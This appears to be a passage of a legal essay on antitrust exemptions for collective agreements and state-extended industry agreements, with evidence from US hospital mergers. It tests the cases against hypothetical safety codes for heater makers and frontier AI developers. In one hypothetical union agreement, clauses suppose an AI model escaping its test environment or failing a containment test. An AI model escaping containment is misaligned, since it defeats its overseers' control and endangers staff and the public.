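The Court has never said how directly an agreement must improve working conditions, and the national cases that Jacobs collected show how far judges can differ. In Germany, unions and retailers agreed on working-time schedules that in effect stopped shops from opening after a certain hour. The Federal Cartel Office weighed the union's interest against the shoppers' and decided in favour of competition. A Berlin appeal court agreed that the schedules restricted competition but upheld them because working time was central to the constitutional right to bargain. In another case, the Federal Labour Court held that collective agreements are outside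 cartel law in principle, and it refused to weigh the interests because it saw no clear standard for doing so. It made an exception for employers who deliberately use a collective agreement to hide a cartel.

Finland's highest administrative court read the exemption more strictly, holding that it covered only clauses directly affecting conditions such as wages, hours and dismissal. A collective agreement in the paper industry had limited employers' freedom to give cleaning and similar work to outside contractors. That limit was not exempt, even though the union could argue that it protected its members' jobs.

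*The high stakes of the antitrust exemption for collective bargaining*, published in the Common Market Law Review in 2025, argues against moving in the Finnish direction. It notes that scholars have concentrated on the self-employed and paid little attention to the purpose condition, while European practice has diverged, some approaches stressing competition and others solidarity. The article warns that closer scrutiny could weaken dialogue between employers and unions and discourage union activity, when unions are declining and employers' organisations are strong. It therefore argues that judges should weigh the harm to equality, distributive justice and democracy as well as the harm to competition.

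The warning about discouragement seems right to me, because a union can't bargain confidently over a clause that a judge might strike out years later. It has less force where employers want the clause for themselves. If shop owners would rather all close at six, a judge who considers only the words "working time" is protecting the owners. The German exception for deliberate abuse is a less burdensome way to deal with this than a general weighing of interests, though such abuse is hard to prove because employers rarely admit it in writing.

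### The American labour exemption

American law has two labour exemptions. The statutory exemption, from acts of 1914 and 1932, protects what a union does alone, such as calling a strike. In United States v. Hutcheson (1941), the Supreme Court required that the union act in its own interest and not combine with non-labour groups. An agreement with an employer is such a combination, so the Court later created a non-statutory exemption for collective agreements, limited in principle to wages and working conditions. In Connell (1975), it explained that federal labour policy could not work if standard wages broke the antitrust laws whenever they affected business competition, but that unions were still not free to help restrain competition in a product market.

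United Mine Workers v. Pennington (1965), which also extended the right to petition to lobbying of executive officials, shows how a union can lose the non-statutory exemption. Small coal operators said that the union had agreed with the large companies to impose the same wages on every mine, regardless of what each could pay, to drive small mines out of business. A uniform wage increase adds more to the cost of each ton at less productive mines. If a large mechanised mine produces 20 tons per worker each day and a small mine produces 10, raising the daily wage from $30 to $40 adds 50 cents a ton to the large mine's costs and a dollar a ton to the small mine's.

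The Court held that a union may agree on wages with a group of employers and then, for its own reasons, demand the same wages elsewhere. But it loses the exemption if it promises the first group that it will impose those terms on their competitors. Even if the demand is identical, the promise takes away the union's freedom to accept less from a struggling mine, which is how a union normally protects its members' jobs.

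In Jewel Tea, the US Supreme Court considered an agreement between a Chicago butchers' union and an association of food retailers that meat counters would open only from nine to six, Monday to Saturday. A supermarket had signed under threat of a strike and then sued. Six justices upheld the agreement, but for different reasons. Three thought the opening hours were so closely tied to the butchers' own hours that genuine bargaining over them was exempt from antitrust law. The other three would have exempted any subject on which labour law requires employers to bargain.

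Albany and Pennington are easier to reconcile than they look. In both the Netherlands and the United States, employers and a union may jointly ask the government to bind the rest of the industry. The mining union in Pennington lost its exemption because it agreed with the large companies to impose terms on the small ones directly, without going through the government.

### A code between developers, and one with a union

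A safety code that frontier developers write among themselves fails both of the Court's conditions. It fails the bargaining condition because every party is a business and nobody represents workers. Jacobs thought that employers who coordinate outside collective bargaining should get no automatic protection, whatever the subject. The code fails the purpose condition because it aims to protect the public, and safer models do not directly improve anyone's pay or hours. The developers also cannot easily argue that safety deserves its own exemption. Albany depended on Treaty provisions that encourage employers and workers to make agreements, and after Pavlov even doctors cannot rely on those provisions.

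It is harder to say what would happen if workers took part in the negotiations. In a hypothetical case, developers A, B and C have research laboratories in the Netherlands and negotiate a safety agreement with a staff union. The refusal clause lets researchers decline, without losing pay, to work on a model that has escaped its test environment. The staffing clause bars anyone from testing dangerous capabilities alone or for more than eight hours. The stop-work clause requires staff at all three companies to stop work on models of similar power when any model fails an agreed containment test, until the union and the companies are satisfied. The parties then ask the minister to extend the agreement to D, which has no union.

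The first argument for the exemption is the agreement's form, since it is a collective agreement that a union has bargained for with employers. Health and safety is also on the Commission's list of working conditions, and people who test whether a model can help to make a pathogen or attack a computer network may be the first people the model harms. The argument holds even though the agreement slows research, because every limit on working hours limits output, and the Court accepted that some restriction of competition is inherent in collective agreements. It also accepted a pension scheme that shut insurers out of a market. The union provides some protection against collusion too, because its members gain little from a higher subscription price and would notice if a safety stop lasted longer than the danger.

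However, the stop-work clause mostly protects other people. If A's model fails, stopping work at B doesn't make B's researchers any safer, and B's customers wait longer for a better model. The Commission would treat the clause as it treats the platforms' division of the city, as a separate restriction inside an otherwise lawful agreement. The bargaining might also be a formality. Employers ordinarily resist what a union asks for, and that conflict is a reason to trust the outcome. Here the companies may want the pause more than the staff do, and might welcome a union's demand for it because they can't safely agree on it directly. Jacobs's good-faith condition was meant for this situation.

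I think the refusal and staffing clauses would be exempt but the stop-work clause, as written, would not. A narrower clause that stopped work only at the laboratory where the test failed would have a much better chance. The union could reply that B's model may have the same undiscovered fault, but it would need evidence that the fault endangered B's staff, and most of the evidence would concern the public. American judges would probably reach a similar result by asking how closely each clause was tied to hours and working conditions, as in Jewel Tea. They would also ask whether the union had promised A, B and C to obtain the same terms from D.

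The minister could extend the refusal and staffing clauses to D, as her predecessor had extended the textile scheme to Albany. If she also extended the stop-work clause, D could argue that she was reinforcing a prohibited agreement, and the union's signature would not defeat that argument.

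## European law on trade agreements that the state makes binding

Outside labour law, an extension order does not protect the signatories of a trade agreement from Article 101, and the order itself may be unlawful. D's objection that a minister may not reinforce a prohibited agreement comes from two disputes over cognac.

### Two disputes over cognac

In the Cognac region of western France, growers sell wine or distilled spirit to dealers, who turn it into cognac. A trade board, the Bureau national interprofessionnel du cognac (BNIC), made rules for both sides. Most of its members were delegates, 19 for the growers and distilling cooperatives and 19 for the dealers and commercial distillers. The Minister for Agriculture appointed them from lists that the trade organisations drew up, and also appointed a government commissioner. Growers and dealers each formed a "family", and an agreement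 normally needed the consent of both.

By 1977 BNIC was having trouble enforcing its prices, according to *Opinion of Advocate General* (1984), Sir Gordon Slynn's advice to the European Court of Justice in the first case. The board asked to use a 1975 French law that let the government extend such agreements to everyone in the trade. Any supply contract that broke an extended agreement was void.

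On 7 November 1980 the two families agreed on minimum prices for the wine, the spirit and the finished cognac, and a ministerial decree extended the agreement twenty days later. A dealer named Clair then bought just over 146 hectolitres of spirit below the minimum. BNIC asked a French court to annul his purchases and award it damages. The European Commission thought that the price Clair had paid would have let him cut his own prices by 27% for cognac in casks and 15% for cognac in bottles.

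BNIC argued that it was a public body and that its agreements merely advised the government, which made the real decision. Slynn replied that the delegates had settled the terms in the commercial interest of their trades, and that public policy came in only after they had agreed. The government had refused to extend the 1982/83 agreement, apparently because its prices were too high for the fight against inflation, and Slynn took this as confirmation that the industry had already made its own decision. An American lawyer would have used the same refusal as evidence of active supervision.

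In BNIC v. Clair (1985), the Court of Justice agreed with Slynn that a minister who extends an agreement does not take it outside Article 101. It also did not matter that the spirit rarely left the region. Mondaq's *Commission guidelines on the effect on trade concept* quotes the Court's reasoning that fixing minimum prices for an intermediate product can affect trade between member states even if nobody trades that product across borders.

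*Clair* dealt with the agreement between the families. Two years later, in *Bureau national interprofessionel du cognac v Yves Aubert* (1987), the European Court of Justice also ruled on the minister's order. For the 1979/80 season, BNIC had limited the pure alcohol that growers could produce and market per hectare and charged a levy on any excess. It sued Aubert, a grower, for 7,916.02 francs. Slynn, again advising the Court, was told that 465 growers had refused to pay, and that five local courts had sided with the growers and one with BNIC.

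The Court held that the levy restricted competition because it penalised any grower who tried to expand, and so tended to "freeze the existing situation". BNIC cited stagnant sales, growing stocks, and the livelihoods of 63,000 growers and about 9,000 people who worked for dealers. The Court answered that BNIC could have raised these points in an application to the Commission for an exemption under the third paragraph of the Article, but it had never applied.

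Member states may not make the competition rules ineffective. A government does so when it extends an agreement that Article 101 prohibits, so the judges found that the French minister's order was unlawful too.

The scheme looked much like California's raisin programme. Growers' nominees helped to write it, a minister gave it legal force, and it held back supply. The government commissioner had adopted the quotas as his own decision in October 1979, based on the board's deliberations, and the families put most of that decision into an agreement a month later. The Court of Justice asked whether businesses had agreed on the restraint, not whether the state had commanded it, as Stone had asked in Parker. Stone's question came from American federalism, whereas the EU's member states had themselves accepted the Treaty's duties.

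For the heater makers, this is worse than not gaining immunity, because Hallam could refuse to charge the $50, as Aubert refused to pay the levy, and argue that the minister had no right to impose the charge.

### When a government may adopt an industry's terms

A government can still restrict competition if it makes the decision itself. The European Court of Justice drew this distinction in *Pascal Van Eycke v ASPA NV* (1988), a case about Belgian savings accounts. Belgium exempted part of the interest on these accounts from tax. In the early 1980s more and more institutions were attracting savers with high rates, and the authorities worried that this also kept borrowing costs high. In December 1985, after a recommendation from the banking regulator, the banks and savings institutions agreed to pay no more than 7%. Some institutions ignored the agreement, so the finance minister set the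 ceilings himself. From March 1986, an account that paid more than the official maximum lost the tax exemption.

Van Eycke went to open an account at a rate that the company ASPA had advertised, but was told that a new decree prevented ASPA from paying it. The Court judged the decree by the rule that a member state may not require, favour or reinforce a prohibited agreement, or leave economic decisions to private businesses. Albany International later invoked the same rule against the Dutch minister.

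The judges also said that a government reinforces an existing cartel only if its measure simply reproduces some or all of the cartel's terms and requires or encourages businesses to follow them. The Belgian government had kept the power to set the maximum rates, and it did not lose that power by consulting the banks' associations first. The Court therefore saw no breach, but it told the Belgian judge to check, if in doubt, that the decree did not merely confirm the method and level of rates that the banks had agreed on.

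A minister may therefore take up an idea after the industry has failed to make it work by agreement, but she should not copy the industry's figure. If her engineers studied the cost of tests and put it at $50 a heater, she could probably adopt that figure, though she would need records showing how she reached it. The Van Eycke rule has little application where no agreement exists. In Meng (1993) the Court let Germany forbid insurance agents to pass their commission on to customers, because the ban did not require, favour or reinforce any agreement between insurers.

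#### Hauliers and barristers

In Reiff (1993), decided on the same day as Meng, the Court accepted a system in which boards of experts from the German road haulage business set freight rates, which became compulsory once the federal transport minister approved them. A customer named Reiff had paid less than the official rate, and a federal agency claimed the difference. The Court gave two reasons for its decision. The experts did not represent the companies they came from, since the law forbade them to take instructions and required them to consider other interests, such as those of farmers and poorer regions. The minister could also attend the meetings and replace a board's rates with his own if they harmed the public interest.

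The European Court of Justice relaxed the first of these conditions in *Criminal proceedings against Manuele Arduino* (2002). After a road accident, an Italian judge had ordered Arduino to pay less than the official minimum for another party's lawyers. The national bar council had drafted the scale of fees, and the Minister for Justice had approved it. The Court upheld the scale even though nothing in Italian law ensured that the barristers would act in the public interest when they drafted it. Agence Europe's *Italian barrister fees not contrary to treaty provisions relating to competition* (2002) reported that a state may ask a professional body for a draft tariff without the final tariff automatically losing its character as legislation. The Court relied on the minister's power to have the draft amended, which meant that the draft was not binding on its own.

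Arduino required less of officials than the American case Ticor, which the insurers lost because the states could not show that anyone had used the power to reject a rate. The history of the Italian scale is ambiguous on that point. According to an opinion written for the European Court of Justice in a later case, the bar council adopted the scale in June 1993 and amended it on 29 September 1994, and the minister approved it on 5 October. The ministry may have insisted on the amendment, or it may have approved the scale within a week without examining it, and the difference would matter to an American court.

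The European Court of Justice had already ruled against Italy in 1998 over a law that required the customs agents' professional body to set a compulsory tariff for every agent in the country. The Court held that Italy had broken the Treaty by letting the body decide the tariff as well as draft it.

#### A minimum price for road safety

Italy lost again over minimum prices for road haulage, in the nearest European equivalent to the heater surcharge case. The government had liberalised haulage rates in 2005 and partly reversed the change in 2008. The revised law required customers to pay hauliers at least the minimum operating costs needed to comply with safety standards, on the theory that hauliers who charged too little would save money on maintenance or drivers' rest. Associations of hauliers and of customers had nine months to agree on the figures. If they failed, a body called the Osservatorio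 would set them.

The European Court of Justice's *Anonima Petroli Italiana SpA v Ministero delle Infrastrutture e dei Trasporti* (2014), usually known as API, arose when oil companies, retailers and other customers challenged the figures. Eight of the Osservatorio's ten members represented associations of hauliers and customers, and two represented the state. The Court treated the body as an association of businesses because its members decided by majority, so the two officials could not block a decision, and the law gave no criteria precise enough to make the others put the public interest first. The Court ruled against the scheme even though customers were represented. Agence Europe's *Italy criticised by Court on road haulage competition* (2014) described the outcome as allowing hauliers to charge less than their operating costs.

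The judges accepted that road safety can be a legitimate aim, but found that the minimum costs went further than that aim required. EU law already limited driving hours, required rest periods and recording equipment, and set vehicle standards, and governments could enforce those rules directly. The Italian law gave a haulier that charged less than the minimum no chance to prove that it complied with every safety rule.

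Hallam could make the same point about the surcharge by showing that it tests its heaters properly and pays for the tests out of its profits. The testing clause is easier to defend under API because it addresses the danger directly, as a limit on driving hours does. But a committee of four heater makers and one official could not write either clause for the whole country unless the minister could change the result.

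### Firms that obey an unlawful order

A company that obeys an extension order may later learn that the order breached EU law. The European Court of Justice considered the position of such companies in *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), or CIF, a case about Italian matches. In 1923 Italy created a consortium of match manufacturers, made membership compulsory and gave the consortium the exclusive right to make and sell matches for the Italian market. The finance ministry set the price, and a committee on which the industry held four of the five seats divided production among the members. The monopoly had weakened by the 1990s, when a German manufacturer complained that it was struggling to distribute its matches in Italy. In 2000 the Italian competition authority declared the legislation contrary to the Treaty and ordered the members to stop sharing out production.

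The Court held that a national competition authority must refuse to apply a law that requires or facilitates a cartel. Whether it may also punish the companies depends on how much choice the law left them:

- If the law compelled the conduct, the authority may not penalise anything the companies did before it set the law aside. They become liable only once its decision is final and they carry on regardless.
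- If the law merely encouraged the conduct or made it easier, the authority may penalise past conduct too, though it must treat the law as a mitigating factor when it sets the fine.

The Court said that compulsion protects companies from claims by other businesses as well as from fines. Temple Lang (2004), writing in the *European Law Review*, noted that companies have no duty to disobey such a law until someone has held it contrary to EU law. Hallam could therefore charge the surcharge from June, when the minister's order took effect, until the following March, when a competition authority's decision against the order became final, and owe nothing for those months. American judges have expressed sympathy for a company in this position, as in the Detroit Edison case, but they have not given it such a clear rule.

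The other four heater makers can claim much less, because nobody had compelled them before June. After June they could say that the order bound both them and Hallam. A competition authority would answer that they had asked for the order, and that under Clair an agreement is still an agreement after a minister extends it.

CIF also shows that a law rarely removes all choice. The ministry fixed the price of matches, but the Court said companies can compete in other ways. The law required the committee to divide up production but did not specify how, and the companies traded quotas among themselves. They also reserved about 15% of the market for imports and agreed to buy matches from Swedish Match, a leading European manufacturer that promised in return not to enter the Italian market directly. The Court left the Italian judges to decide how much of this the state had required, but it pointed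 out that officials had no effective way of controlling the committee. The authority had found that a second committee, made up entirely of consortium members, was doing the first one's work.

### The exception for farming

EU law gives farmers a lawful way to agree on rules for their industry and have a government extend them, which is what the cognac board wanted. The Treaty lets the EU legislature decide how far competition rules apply to agricultural products. This special treatment did not cover cognac in Aubert because the Treaty's list of agricultural products omits spirits, which the Court classed as industrial goods.

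The current rules are in EU Regulation 1308/2013, as amended in 2021. Under Article 164, a member state may make a recognised organisation's rules binding on non-members in the same economic area for a limited period. The organisation must be representative, which generally means accounting for at least two thirds of the production, trade or processing of the product in that area. The threshold is 60% for producer organisations in fruit and vegetables. An organisation made up only of producers must also include more than half of the producers concerned.

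Suppose a region has 900 apple growers who produce 90,000 tonnes a year. A producer organisation with 460 growers and 55,000 tonnes has 51% of the growers and 61% of the volume, so it qualifies to have its rules extended to the rest. If 300 large growers with 75,000 tonnes formed an organisation, they would have 83% of the volume but only a third of the growers, and the government could not extend their rules to the 600 small ones. The heater code would pass the test on numbers because four of the five makers support it. A code agreed by three dominant AI developers would fail that test if twenty smaller developers did not support it.

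The state may make an agreement binding only for limited purposes, which include environmental protection, plant and animal health, food safety, research, and production rules stricter than the law requires. It may also make outsiders help pay for activities that benefit the whole trade, but only to cover the actual costs of those activities. Under this rule, each heater maker would pay its share of the laboratory's bills and decide for itself whether to recover the money from customers.

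#### What farm organisations may agree

Article 210 takes certain agreements by interbranch organisations, which, like BNIC, bring producers together with processors or traders, outside Article 101. The agreement must serve one of the aims in the Regulation, such as better market information or higher quality. Until 2021 an organisation had to notify the Commission and wait two months for any objection. Now it may ask the Commission for an opinion, which should arrive within four months. If the Commission later decides that an agreement fails the conditions, its decision normally applies only to the future.

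The exemption does not cover agreements that fix prices or quotas, divide up the EU's internal market, or eliminate competition for a substantial proportion of the products. Article 164 sets the same limits on any rule that a government extends. If cognac spirits had been a farm product, these limits would have ruled out both the 1980 minimum prices and the 1979 levy on production above the quota. Despite the ban on quotas, a separate article lets a member state limit the supply of products with a protected name, such as certain cheeses and hams, after two thirds of the producers have agreed. The state makes that rule itself, and the rule may not fix prices.

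Article 210a, which the 2021 reform added, lets farmers agree, alone or with processors and shops, to meet a sustainability standard for the environment, pesticide use or animal welfare that is higher than the law demands. Article 101 does not apply as long as every restriction in the agreement is indispensable to the standard. The parties need not prove that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, as Article 101(3) would require. A competition authority can still order them to change or end the agreement if it would otherwise exclude competition.

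The article does not list forbidden terms, so farmers might be able to justify a common price supplement if nobody would pay for better barns without one. It also gives no power to bind outsiders, so a recognised organisation would have to use Article 164 for that, and the government could then extend the barn standard but not the supplement. This division would suit the heater code well, because officials could reject price terms under a fixed rule and would have to judge only the safety rule.

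Developers cannot use any of these articles, because they do not sell farm products. The EU legislature has more freedom to set aside competition rules for farm products than for software, but national governments have no such freedom for either.

### Dutch attempts to close coal plants and raise standards

The Netherlands, where the Albany case began, has looked for a legal way to allow agreements outside farming that benefit the public. In 2013 more than forty organisations, among them employers, unions, environmental groups and the government, negotiated a national energy agreement. It included a plan to close five coal-fired power plants from the 1980s, which made up about a tenth of the country's generating capacity. The plants' owners were competitors, so a joint closure was an agreement to reduce output. The parties asked the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), the Dutch competition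 authority, whether the closure was lawful.

ACM compared the costs and benefits under the equivalent of Article 101(3). It estimated that closing the plants would raise the wholesale price of electricity by about 0.9% between 2016 and 2021 and cost consumers about €75 million a year. It valued the benefits from lower emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot at about €30 million a year. It gave no value to the reduction in carbon dioxide, because the EU limits total emissions from power plants and heavy industry and lets companies trade the allowances. ACM assumed that other companies would use the allowances the Dutch plants no longer needed. The estimated costs therefore exceeded the benefits by about €45 million a year, and in September 2013 ACM advised that the agreement would probably break the law.

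The carbon calculation decided the result, and it depended on a choice the parties could have made differently. If somebody had bought and cancelled the spare emission allowances, emissions across the EU would have fallen, and ACM would have had another benefit to weigh against the cost. The parties to an AI code would have to defend a much less certain estimate, since ACM at least had market prices for electricity and known quantities of pollution.

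The plants closed anyway when the government raised the minimum efficiency for coal plants in two steps. Three could not lawfully operate after 2015, and the other two could not after mid-2017. The owners needed no exemption, because they were complying with a general environmental rule. An electricity customer might have argued that the rule reinforced the agreement, but the owners had never carried out the agreement, and the state had chosen the standard and the dates.

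Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and processors planned to stop selling the cheapest intensively reared chicken, but the Dutch competition authority, ACM, concluded in 2015 that consumers valued the improvement in animal welfare less than it would cost them. The government then proposed a law under which companies and other groups could ask a minister to make a sustainability initiative binding on everyone. It sent the bill to parliament in July 2019.

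The drafters avoided the simple extension order that had failed in Aubert. The minister would have had to consult the public, assess the effects on sustainability and the market, and issue the rule as her own legislation. She could have refused or changed the proposal. In theory this met the Van Eycke test, since the industry would only have supplied a draft, as the Italian barristers did. But the companies would still have had to discuss the draft among themselves first, and the bill could not exempt those talks from Article 101. If the supermarkets had stopped selling the cheap chicken while they waited for the minister's answer, they would have been carrying out a private agreement.

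The bill stalled in the lower house and did not become law. Meanwhile, ACM published draft guidelines in 2020, promising more lenient treatment for agreements that reduce environmental damage. The guidelines gave some reassurance to companies that wanted to cooperate, but a supermarket could still choose to keep selling the cheapest chicken.

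## Evidence on whether state supervision restrains prices

The best evidence on whether state supervision keeps prices down comes from American hospitals. Since the 1990s, some states have let competing hospitals merge under a certificate of public advantage (COPA). The state approves the merger if it expects the benefits to outweigh the loss of competition, and then regulates the merged hospital. The hospitals rely on that regulation for state-action immunity, without which the FTC would probably try to stop the merger. According to an FTC staff paper (2022), states had approved ten certificates by 2022, seven of which united the only two general hospitals in an area.

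Merged firms, unlike cartel members, do not have to police one another. But in both cases the state must decide what sellers may charge once they have stopped competing.

### What a certificate requires

Chun, Duarte and colleagues found in *Evaluating Substitutes for Federal Antitrust* (2025) that every certificate limits either the growth of the hospital's prices or its profit margin. Other common conditions are public reports on the quality of care, a promise to share cost savings with local residents, and limits on the terms the hospital may demand from health insurers. The state health department usually supervises, often with the attorney general's help.

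A price cap limits what a hospital may charge or how fast its charges may rise. A margin cap limits profit as a share of revenue, so a hospital can still raise prices if its costs rise. Suppose a hospital takes in $100 million, spends $97 million and may keep a margin of 3%. If it lets its costs rise by 20%, to $116.4 million, it can collect $120 million from the same patients and still obey the cap.

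### Four early certificates

Hospital prices rise almost everywhere, so a study has to estimate what the merged hospital would have charged without the merger. Garmon and Bhatt (2022), in *Certificates of Public Advantage and Hospital Mergers*, did this for the four mergers of competing hospitals that states had shielded before 2015. For each one they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other hospital systems in the same state that stands in for the merged hospital had it never merged. The gap between the two after the merger is the estimated effect. The FTC paper reports these price changes, measured against comparison hospitals:

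| Hospital system | Main limit | Under supervision | After supervision ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Health, North Carolina, 1995–2016 | Caps on margins and costs | 25% rise on average | At least 38% rise |
| Benefis Health, Montana, 1996–2009 | Cap on revenue from patients | No extra rise | At least 20% rise |
| Palmetto Health, South Carolina, from 1997 | Rate and revenue controls, which the state loosened in 2003 | No extra rise up to 2008 | No estimate |
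| MaineHealth, Maine, 2009–2015 | 3% margin cap at the hospital it bought | 8–13% rise at that hospital, 38% at its uncapped main hospital | Almost 50% at the capped hospital, 62% at the main one |

The 38% and 62% figures for MaineHealth both appear to be measured from before the merger, because the FTC paper gives 50% as the average for the whole period.

Mission's regulators capped its costs as well as its margins, which should have blocked the manoeuvre in the $120 million example. Yet an earlier study also found that Mission raised its prices by at least 20% more than its peers between 1996 and 2008. Maine's cap covered only the small hospital that MaineHealth had bought. The price rise there was small enough to be chance, while the main hospital in Portland, 20 miles away, raised its prices freely. A minister who capped the heater surcharge would also have to watch what the makers charged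 for installation and spare parts.

Montana's supervision worked best. Its justice department capped revenue at Benefis and audited the hospital every year, and Benefis's prices closely followed those in towns that still had two competing hospitals. Palmetto's record is harder to interpret because other hospitals in Columbia still competed with it. Palmetto's application had cited that competition as a limit on its power to raise prices.

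Garmon and Bhatt conclude that a well-designed certificate can hold prices down where no competition remains, but that two of the four were poorly designed and let the hospitals evade them. Each estimate rests on one merger and a few comparison systems, so an unrelated local change could account for part of it. Garmon and Bhatt measure price as average revenue per inpatient not covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, so their figures leave out outpatient charges.

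### Regulated mergers against unregulated ones

Chun and colleagues compared 39 hospitals in seven mergers that had state immunity and supervision with 166 hospitals in 44 unregulated mergers. The unregulated mergers all took place in states that have had a certificate law, either before the law passed or after its repeal. Supervised mergers tend to happen in places with fewer hospitals, so the economists gave more weight to unregulated mergers in similarly concentrated markets. They measured both groups against 266 hospitals that had not merged.

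Over the first four years, the supervised hospitals' prices fell 7.3% relative to those of hospitals that had not merged, while prices at hospitals in the unregulated mergers rose 6%. This is the strongest evidence that supervision restrains prices.

The same study found that quality of care declined. It tracked deaths within 30 days among Medicare patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. The death rate, initially about 13.8%, rose by 0.8 percentage points after supervised mergers and by 0.5 after unregulated ones. The overall difference could be due to chance, but the differences for heart attacks (0.9 points) and heart failure (0.7 points) are statistically significant.

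The paper explains the result with a simple model. Let *P* be the capped price, *c* the basic cost of treating a patient and *d* the cost of each unit of quality. Let *e* be the percentage by which patient numbers rise when quality rises by 1%. The hospital makes the most profit by choosing the quality level

*z* = [*e* / (1 + *e*)] × (*P* − *c*) / *d*

If quality is measured in dollars spent per patient, *d* is 1. With a price of $10,000, a basic cost of $6,000 and *e* equal to one third, the hospital spends a quarter of the $4,000 difference, or $1,000, on quality. A merger leaves patients with fewer places to go, so *e* might fall to one quarter, and the hospital would then spend $800. If the state also cut the price to $9,000, the hospital would spend $600. A price cap therefore weakens the hospital's reason to spend on anything that the state does not also measure.

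The model predicts that the hospitals with the lowest price growth have the worst mortality. Chun and colleagues found this pattern among supervised mergers, and no clear pattern among the others. They report that mortality was 0.83 points higher for each percentage point that price growth was lower. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size, which looks much too large because prices fell by 7.3% on average and mortality rose by only 0.8 points.

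They also estimated that certificates save $551 million a year in spending but cause a loss of life worth $575 million, and concluded that certificates are a poor substitute for federal enforcement. But the saving is measured against unregulated mergers, while the loss of life is measured against hospitals that did not merge. If both were measured against no merger, the saving would fall to about $300 million and certificates would look clearly bad. Measured against an unregulated merger, the loss of life would probably be smaller and the saving unchanged, so supervision might be the better option. Whether certificates are worthwhile therefore depends on whether the state could have stopped the merger.

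The study has other limitations. It is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. It excludes Mission and Benefis, which merged too early for its method, and its four-year window does not cover what happened when supervision ended. Ballad Health runs 20 hospitals, so it may make up about half of the supervised group, and the four years studied for Ballad included the pandemic.

One of the seven mergers, Phoebe Putney's in Albany, Georgia, had no certificate. *Hospital mergers and antitrust immunity* (Garmon and Kmitch, 2018) found that prices in Albany rose sharply in the first year after that merger and then moved back towards those of the comparison group, while quality fell on many measures. Since prices there moderated without a certificate, supervision may not be the only reason they moderate elsewhere.

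### Ballad Health

Ballad Health formed in January 2018, when the two main hospital chains on the border between Tennessee and Virginia merged with both states' approval. The current Tennessee terms, in Ballad Health's *Fifth Amended and Restated TOC Governing the COPA* (2026), include an article on price limits and contracts with insurers. Ballad appears to have kept to the limits. The Tennessee Department of Health's *TDH COPA Department Annual Report FY2025* says the state's monitor confirmed that Ballad complied with its terms on pricing, charity care and capital spending for fiscal year 2025.

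In its own defence, Ballad Health (2022) said that it had reduced the overall cost of healthcare in the region and that its agreement keeps its prices below those of similar organisations. But a hospital can comply with a price cap and still overcharge, for example if the cap allows increases of 4% a year when competition would have held them to 2%.

The state's scoring of quality was weak. KFF Health News' *Tennessee Gives This Hospital Monopoly an A Grade*, a 2024 investigation, found that the health department gave Ballad full credit on dozens of quality measures for reporting any value. Quality made up 20% of the annual score, and three quarters of that was for reporting alone, so KFF Health News calculated that performance decided only 5% of the total. Over four fiscal years, Ballad missed about three quarters of the quality targets.

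Tennessee then proposed giving quality more weight but lowering the overall standard Ballad had to meet. The state gave no numerical score for fiscal year 2025 because it was revising the scoring system, according to Ballad Health's *FY25 Ballad Amended Annual Report*.

Ballad blames the pandemic for its struggles with quality, which is plausible given the timing. KFF Health News reported that Ballad had largely kept its hospitals open, in a region where closures would leave people far from care. This was what the merger's supporters most wanted. FTC staff respond that a hospital about to fail would not need a certificate, because the agency would be unlikely to challenge a merger that rescued it. They add that in the last four mergers they investigated that received certificates, the hospitals had enough money to operate separately.

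In 2026 Tennessee's legislators considered ending the certificate early. Electric 94.9's *Subcommittee approves bill to terminate Ballad Health COPA agreement* describes a bill that would end the health department's oversight in mid-2028. The attorney general would keep limited oversight of existing pricing agreements for five years, or until Ballad faced competition for inpatients. State Senator Rusty Crowe argued that Ballad would then be subject to monopoly law again, Healthcare Dive reported.

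In a letter of 1 April on the bill (FTC, 2026), three senior FTC officials objected that ending oversight does not bring back the lost competitor. A new hospital in Tennessee needs state permission, and existing hospitals can oppose the application. Manchester Times' *Trump FTC warns TN against repealing Ballad hospital monopoly* reports that the plan was to remove that barrier only in 2030, two years after the certificate ended, and that the officials called the result in many ways the "worst possible outcome for patients". Tennessee has kept the later date, and new acute care hospitals will be exempt from the permission requirement starting in July 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Tennessee's Hospital Rule Changes Trail Its Federal Grant Pledge* (2026).

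### Liquor prices that nobody reviews

About a dozen states have used "post-and-hold" laws for alcohol, under which officials collect prices but, unlike the hospital regulators, do not try to judge them. Each wholesaler files its prices with the state, which lets its rivals see them, and must then keep to them for a fixed period, such as a month. In Connecticut, a wholesaler may lower its price to match a rival's filing but may not undercut it.

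Suppose two wholesalers buy the same whisky for $15 a bottle and sell it for $20, each selling 500 bottles a month and earning $2,500. In an ordinary market, one could cut its price to $19, take all 1,000 sales and earn $4,000. Under post-and-hold, the other sees the filed price and matches it, so each still sells about 500 bottles but earns only $2,000. Neither has a reason to cut its price, even though they have never spoken to each other.

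In a 2012 article, the economists James Cooper and Joshua Wright compared alcohol consumption over several decades in states with and without these laws. They estimated that the laws reduced consumption by 2% to 8%, which suggests that the laws raised prices, but they found no measurable reduction in drunk-driving accidents or underage drinking. They inferred the price effect from consumption, and states that kept the laws may differ in other ways that they could not fully account for.

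Christopher Conlon and Nirupama Rao had better price data, from manufacturers and wholesalers of spirits in Connecticut, and used it to model what buyers would do if the state replaced post-and-hold with a tax. They found that, for the same total amount of alcohol, post-and-hold makes premium brands much more expensive than a tax would and leaves buyers worse off. The extra money also goes to wholesalers instead of the state. Their comparison depends on a model of one state's market, but it is directly relevant to agreements that restrict a harmful product for the public's good. A government that wants less drinking can achieve it with less harm to buyers by taxing alcohol than by discouraging wholesalers from competing.

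### What better supervisors had

Montana's certificate capped revenue, so officials could check compliance by comparing a year's revenue with the cap. Maine's margin cap was just as easy to check but covered the wrong hospital. A measurable condition therefore works only if it covers every way the company could recover the money, including by lowering the quality of what it sells.

A state can cut its supervision staff after it approves a merger. Soon after West Virginia approved a hospital merger in Huntington in 2016, its legislature abolished the supervising agency's salaried board, halved the agency's funding and cut many of its staff, including the people who had evaluated the certificate. Virginia still has supervision staff, a technical panel and an advisory council for Ballad, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *FY25 Annual Assessment*. No study has tested whether larger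 staffs produce lower prices. One attorney oversaw Mission for North Carolina for nearly 20 years, and he now advises states against certificates because hospitals can evade the rules and eventually escape them.

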